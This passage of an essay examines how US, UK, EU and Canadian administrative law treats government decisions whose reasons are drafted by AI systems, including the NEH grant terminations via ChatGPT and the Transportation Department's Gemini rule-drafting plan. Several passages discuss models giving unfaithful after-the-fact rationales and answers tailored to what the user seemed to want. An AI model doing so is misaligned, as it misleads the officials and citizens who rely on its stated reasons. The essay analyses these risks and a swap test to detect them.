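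The second failing covers part of completeness. The housing page gives no figure for evictions under allowances, an omission much like failing to consider airbags. But a court normally looks at the material the agency had, which won't include two evaluations that nobody found. When an American agency makes a regulation, it usually has to invite public comments and answer the significant ones, so a tenants' group could send in the missing evaluations. Nobody outside government can do that for a confidential submission to a minister.

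In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister is not automatically treated as knowing what officials know. Under English law, a decision may therefore be unlawful if the briefing leaves out something the minister is legally bound to consider.

American judges ask whether an agency's choice was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. *Department of Commerce* concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Census Bureau advised the commerce secretary to use existing government records instead. With records alone, it would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census also asked. But it expected its model for those estimates to be accurate, and it warned that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households. The secretary preferred the more complete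 data, and the Court accepted this because the evidence did not point to a single reasonable answer. An agency could likewise choose either grants or allowances on the same evidence, provided it explained how it had weighed evictions against incomes.

### Reasons given at the time

A court judges an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares bought during a reorganisation. The Commission had relied on earlier court decisions that did not support it. Its lawyers then offered a better argument, but the Supreme Court refused to consider it and sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result, this time giving the better reasons itself, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

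*Chenery* therefore prevents an agency from adding reasons later, but it doesn't require the stated reasons to have produced the decision. A court would treat a model's rationale as timely if the agency adopted it before deciding, even if the model wrote it after choosing what to recommend. If someone sued and the agency's lawyers then asked a chatbot for a stronger explanation, the rule would prevent the agency from relying on it.

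### What officials had in mind

Courts are reluctant to ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the agriculture secretary under oath about how he studied the evidence and consulted his staff before setting rates at a stockyard. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, and compared it to questioning a judge about how he reached a judgment. Courts normally presume that officials did their jobs properly. Unstated political reasons alongside the stated ones also don't by themselves make an agency's decision unlawful.

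*Department of Commerce* is the exception. The secretary's only stated reason for the citizenship question was that the Justice Department wanted better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But he had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the documents suggested he was thinking about voting rights then. His policy director didn't know why the secretary wanted the question, but considered it his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce staff approached two other offices before the secretary contacted the attorney general himself, and the staff helped write the request that the Justice Department then sent to Commerce.

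A majority of the Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. It wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before rejected an adequate explanation solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought that a false reason could matter only if it had played no part in the decision, and that an agency's records would rarely prove this. The 2020 census went ahead without the question.

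The majority in *Department of Commerce* came close to requiring faithfulness, but only from officials and only in an extreme case. Suppose an AI system recommends grants because the request hinted at them, then justifies the choice by evictions prevented per pound. If the official finds that argument convincing and acts on it, it becomes the official's genuine reason. The decision could then satisfy *State Farm*, *Chenery* and *Department of Commerce* even if the model's rationale was completely unfaithful.

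The exception is more likely to apply if the official had already chosen grants for some other reason and then asked the system for the best rationale. Even then, the Court saw nothing generally wrong with officials who start with a preference and have staff look for legal grounds. A challenger would need evidence that the stated reason was a pretence, and the official's prompt to the system might provide that evidence.

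### The humanities grants

A case decided in May 2026 shows how such evidence can emerge. In spring 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Endowment's staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the Endowment's staff had not linked to DEI. Without defining DEI, he asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" and requested an explanation of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

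The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found the terminations unlawful. The government had argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She found that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's rationales wholesale. The government could not give one example of Fox reading a rationale, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant.

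On this view, a government is responsible for an AI rationale it adopts. McMahon did not decide whether adopting an AI rationale satisfies the duty to give reasons, because the ruling rested on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority over the grants. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

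The grantees could not have discovered ChatGPT's role from their termination letters, which cited the president's agenda and the Endowment's new priorities. The letters carried the name of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who testified that he had not known about ChatGPT. When lawyers showed him some of its rationales, he agreed that they did not justify the terminations. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more in January 2026, nine months after the terminations, because McMahon had ordered it to complete the record.

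McMahon suspected that ChatGPT's answers reflected what Fox seemed to want, mainly because the rationales were so poor. Better evidence would come from a swap test, in which someone asks the same model to explain why each grant did *not* relate to DEI and counts how often it does so. The *Morgan* rule protects officials from intrusive questioning, but it is hard to see why software should need the same protection. To run the test, a challenger would need the prompt and access to the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time the case is heard.

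### Whether signing is enough

Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency cannot meet its duties by rubber-stamping a model's work. They consider an extreme case in which a model chooses the policy, justifies it and answers the public's comments, and a person does little more than sign. DOGE had proposed something similar for repealing regulations, with 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and 0.01 seconds per public comment.

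Their argument has four parts:

- The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the material before it makes a rule. Someone who only signs has not considered it.
- Agencies that rely on mathematical models must explain and defend their assumptions and methods. An agency that relies on a language model should therefore have to explain why it chose that model, how it prompted it and how it checked the output.
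- One appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of public comments may breach the duty to consider them. A model's summaries could be skewed too.
- Officials must not approach a rule with an unalterably closed mind. A model told to defend a proposal may be unable to concede that a critic is right.

The last part seems the weakest. Ascher and Lewis know of no case where anyone has proved that an official's mind was closed in this sense, and a model's failure to change its recommendation matters less if a person can overrule it. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) calls the arguments against rubber-stamping "reasonable—albeit untested".

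What the law requires when officials rely on an AI system depends largely on whether courts treat the system like a member of staff or like a mathematical model. Senior officials often sign papers that other people wrote, and in an earlier *Morgan* case, from 1936, the Supreme Court accepted that staff could sift and analyse the evidence, provided that the person deciding also considered it. An official who reads an AI system's draft and agrees with it has probably done enough if the system counts as staff, but if it counts as a mathematical model, the agency must also defend its choice and use of the tool.

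The comparison with a mathematical model seems better where the official relies on the system's judgement. An official can ask a colleague what they read and why they left something out, and hold them responsible for the answer. The system will also generate answers to these questions, but its account of how it reached a conclusion may be wrong, as the tests of stated reasoning showed. The comparison is less useful where the system only improves the wording of an argument officials have worked out themselves.

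Ascher and Lewis think Congress wanted agencies to deliberate as well as give reasons. When people had to write every justification, a long and coherent one was fair evidence that somebody had worked through the problem. A model can now produce the same text in minutes, so the text is much weaker evidence of deliberation. The opposing view is that sound reasons are sound whoever wrote them, much as Górski argues about legal justification. That view is reasonable if reasons exist only to give courts and the public something to test.

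Rubber-stamping would also be hard to prove, because courts presume that officials did their jobs properly. McMahon's point about Fox suggests that an honest agency could defend itself by showing that officials rejected or substantially changed some of the AI's proposals and recorded why. For a single decision, a better test may be whether the official can defend it without consulting the AI again. An official who has adopted the case for grants as their own should be able to explain why the pilot's result would hold elsewhere and what evidence would change their mind.

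### The case for AI drafting

Supporters of AI in rulemaking argue that officials will have more time for the substance if software does the tedious work, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Many academics have long thought American rulemaking too slow.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* that nothing in administrative law inherently forbids an agency from using a well-tested AI tool, even to help make policy. He adds that refusing to use a tool that demonstrably did better than people could itself be arbitrary.

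An agency can test a tool that sorts thousands of similar forms by checking its results against the right answers, but it can't do this for a decision it makes only once. Coglianese's example is the US limit on ozone in the air, which ChatGPT recommended lowering from 70 parts per billion to 60. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit just because ChatGPT recommended it. Officials would still have to review the health evidence, compare alternative limits and explain their choice.

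Coglianese describes chatbots as predicting plausible words rather than comparing the consequences of policies. This objection applies less to a current agent that can retrieve the health studies and calculate the effects of several limits. Such an agent could draft much of the analysis, but someone would still have to establish that it was right, and could not rely on its confident tone to do so.

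Likewise, a record of good advice on 500 earlier questions would give the agency some reason to take the housing recommendation seriously, but the agency would still need evidence about grants and allowances.

### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Department of Transportation has gone further than most in using AI to draft rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work. When given a topic, Gemini produced something resembling a notice of a proposed rule, though one attendee recalled that the text of the regulation itself was missing. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

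The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Meeting notes quote him: "We want good enough." The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into the preambles of the department's rules "word salad". An American agency uses the preamble to explain a rule and answer its critics, so a court looks there for the agency's reasons.

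This account relies on records and staff members' memories. Two federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

The department's later written policy, headed 26 August, is more cautious. It requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a document that records a final action (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). It does not specify what validation involves or how long it should take, and its effective date is still the placeholder "JULY XX, 2026".

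*Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that proper checking would probably take longer than having experts write the rule, but it gives no figures. The evidence-review trial described earlier suggests that thorough checking could use up most of the time saved, though not necessarily more.

The department's policy also requires it to delete prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system, so the policy doesn't permit them to destroy evidence the law requires them to keep. But they have to recognise within a week that a prompt matters. In the humanities case, the plaintiffs waited nine months for the documents that revealed the use of ChatGPT.

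People who want to know whether an agency used AI to help write a rule could ask in public comments. Ascher thinks the agency would probably have to give a reasoned response to a comment that made legal and policy arguments for disclosure. It could still refuse to disclose this if it explained why.

### Written rules on explanation

Some governments have written rules specifically for decisions that involve AI or other automated systems. Three well-known ones differ in what they cover and what they require:

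| Rule | Does it cover advice on policy? | What must officials explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | No. It covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about particular people or organisations | How and why they reached the decision, in more detail where the stakes are higher |
| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | No. It covers certain decisions that seriously affect an individual | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
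| The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Yes, if the tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public | What the tool does, how it works and how staff use it, but not the reasons for any one output |

The Canadian and European rules can apply to advice given to an official about an individual case. If a system recommended refusing one tenant a grant and an official agreed, the tenant might be entitled to an explanation. Neither rule would entitle anyone to an explanation of why a system recommended a national policy of grants rather than allowances.

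Canada's directive comes closest to requiring officials to give the actual causes of a decision. When a higher-stakes decision goes against someone, the explanation must include the main factors that led to it. Read literally, this requirement rules out an explanation that omits a decisive factor, however reasonable it sounds. But the directive does not include a test of faithfulness like those researchers use, so an official could repeat the system's own account of those factors in good faith and be wrong.

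Article 86 requires information that an official can more easily know, such as whether a person saw the system's score before deciding and how much weight they gave it. These are facts about the procedure, and the article does not require anyone to trace what happened inside the model.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the relevant high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal listed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, on which Article 86 depends, among the provisions to be postponed, but not Article 86 itself. This delay would leave it unclear whether people could use the right in the meantime.

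The UK standard, which is government policy rather than statute, led to the public records on Parlex and Redbox. The Parlex record can help an official judge what a search might have missed, but it doesn't show why Parlex selected particular speeches for a given briefing.
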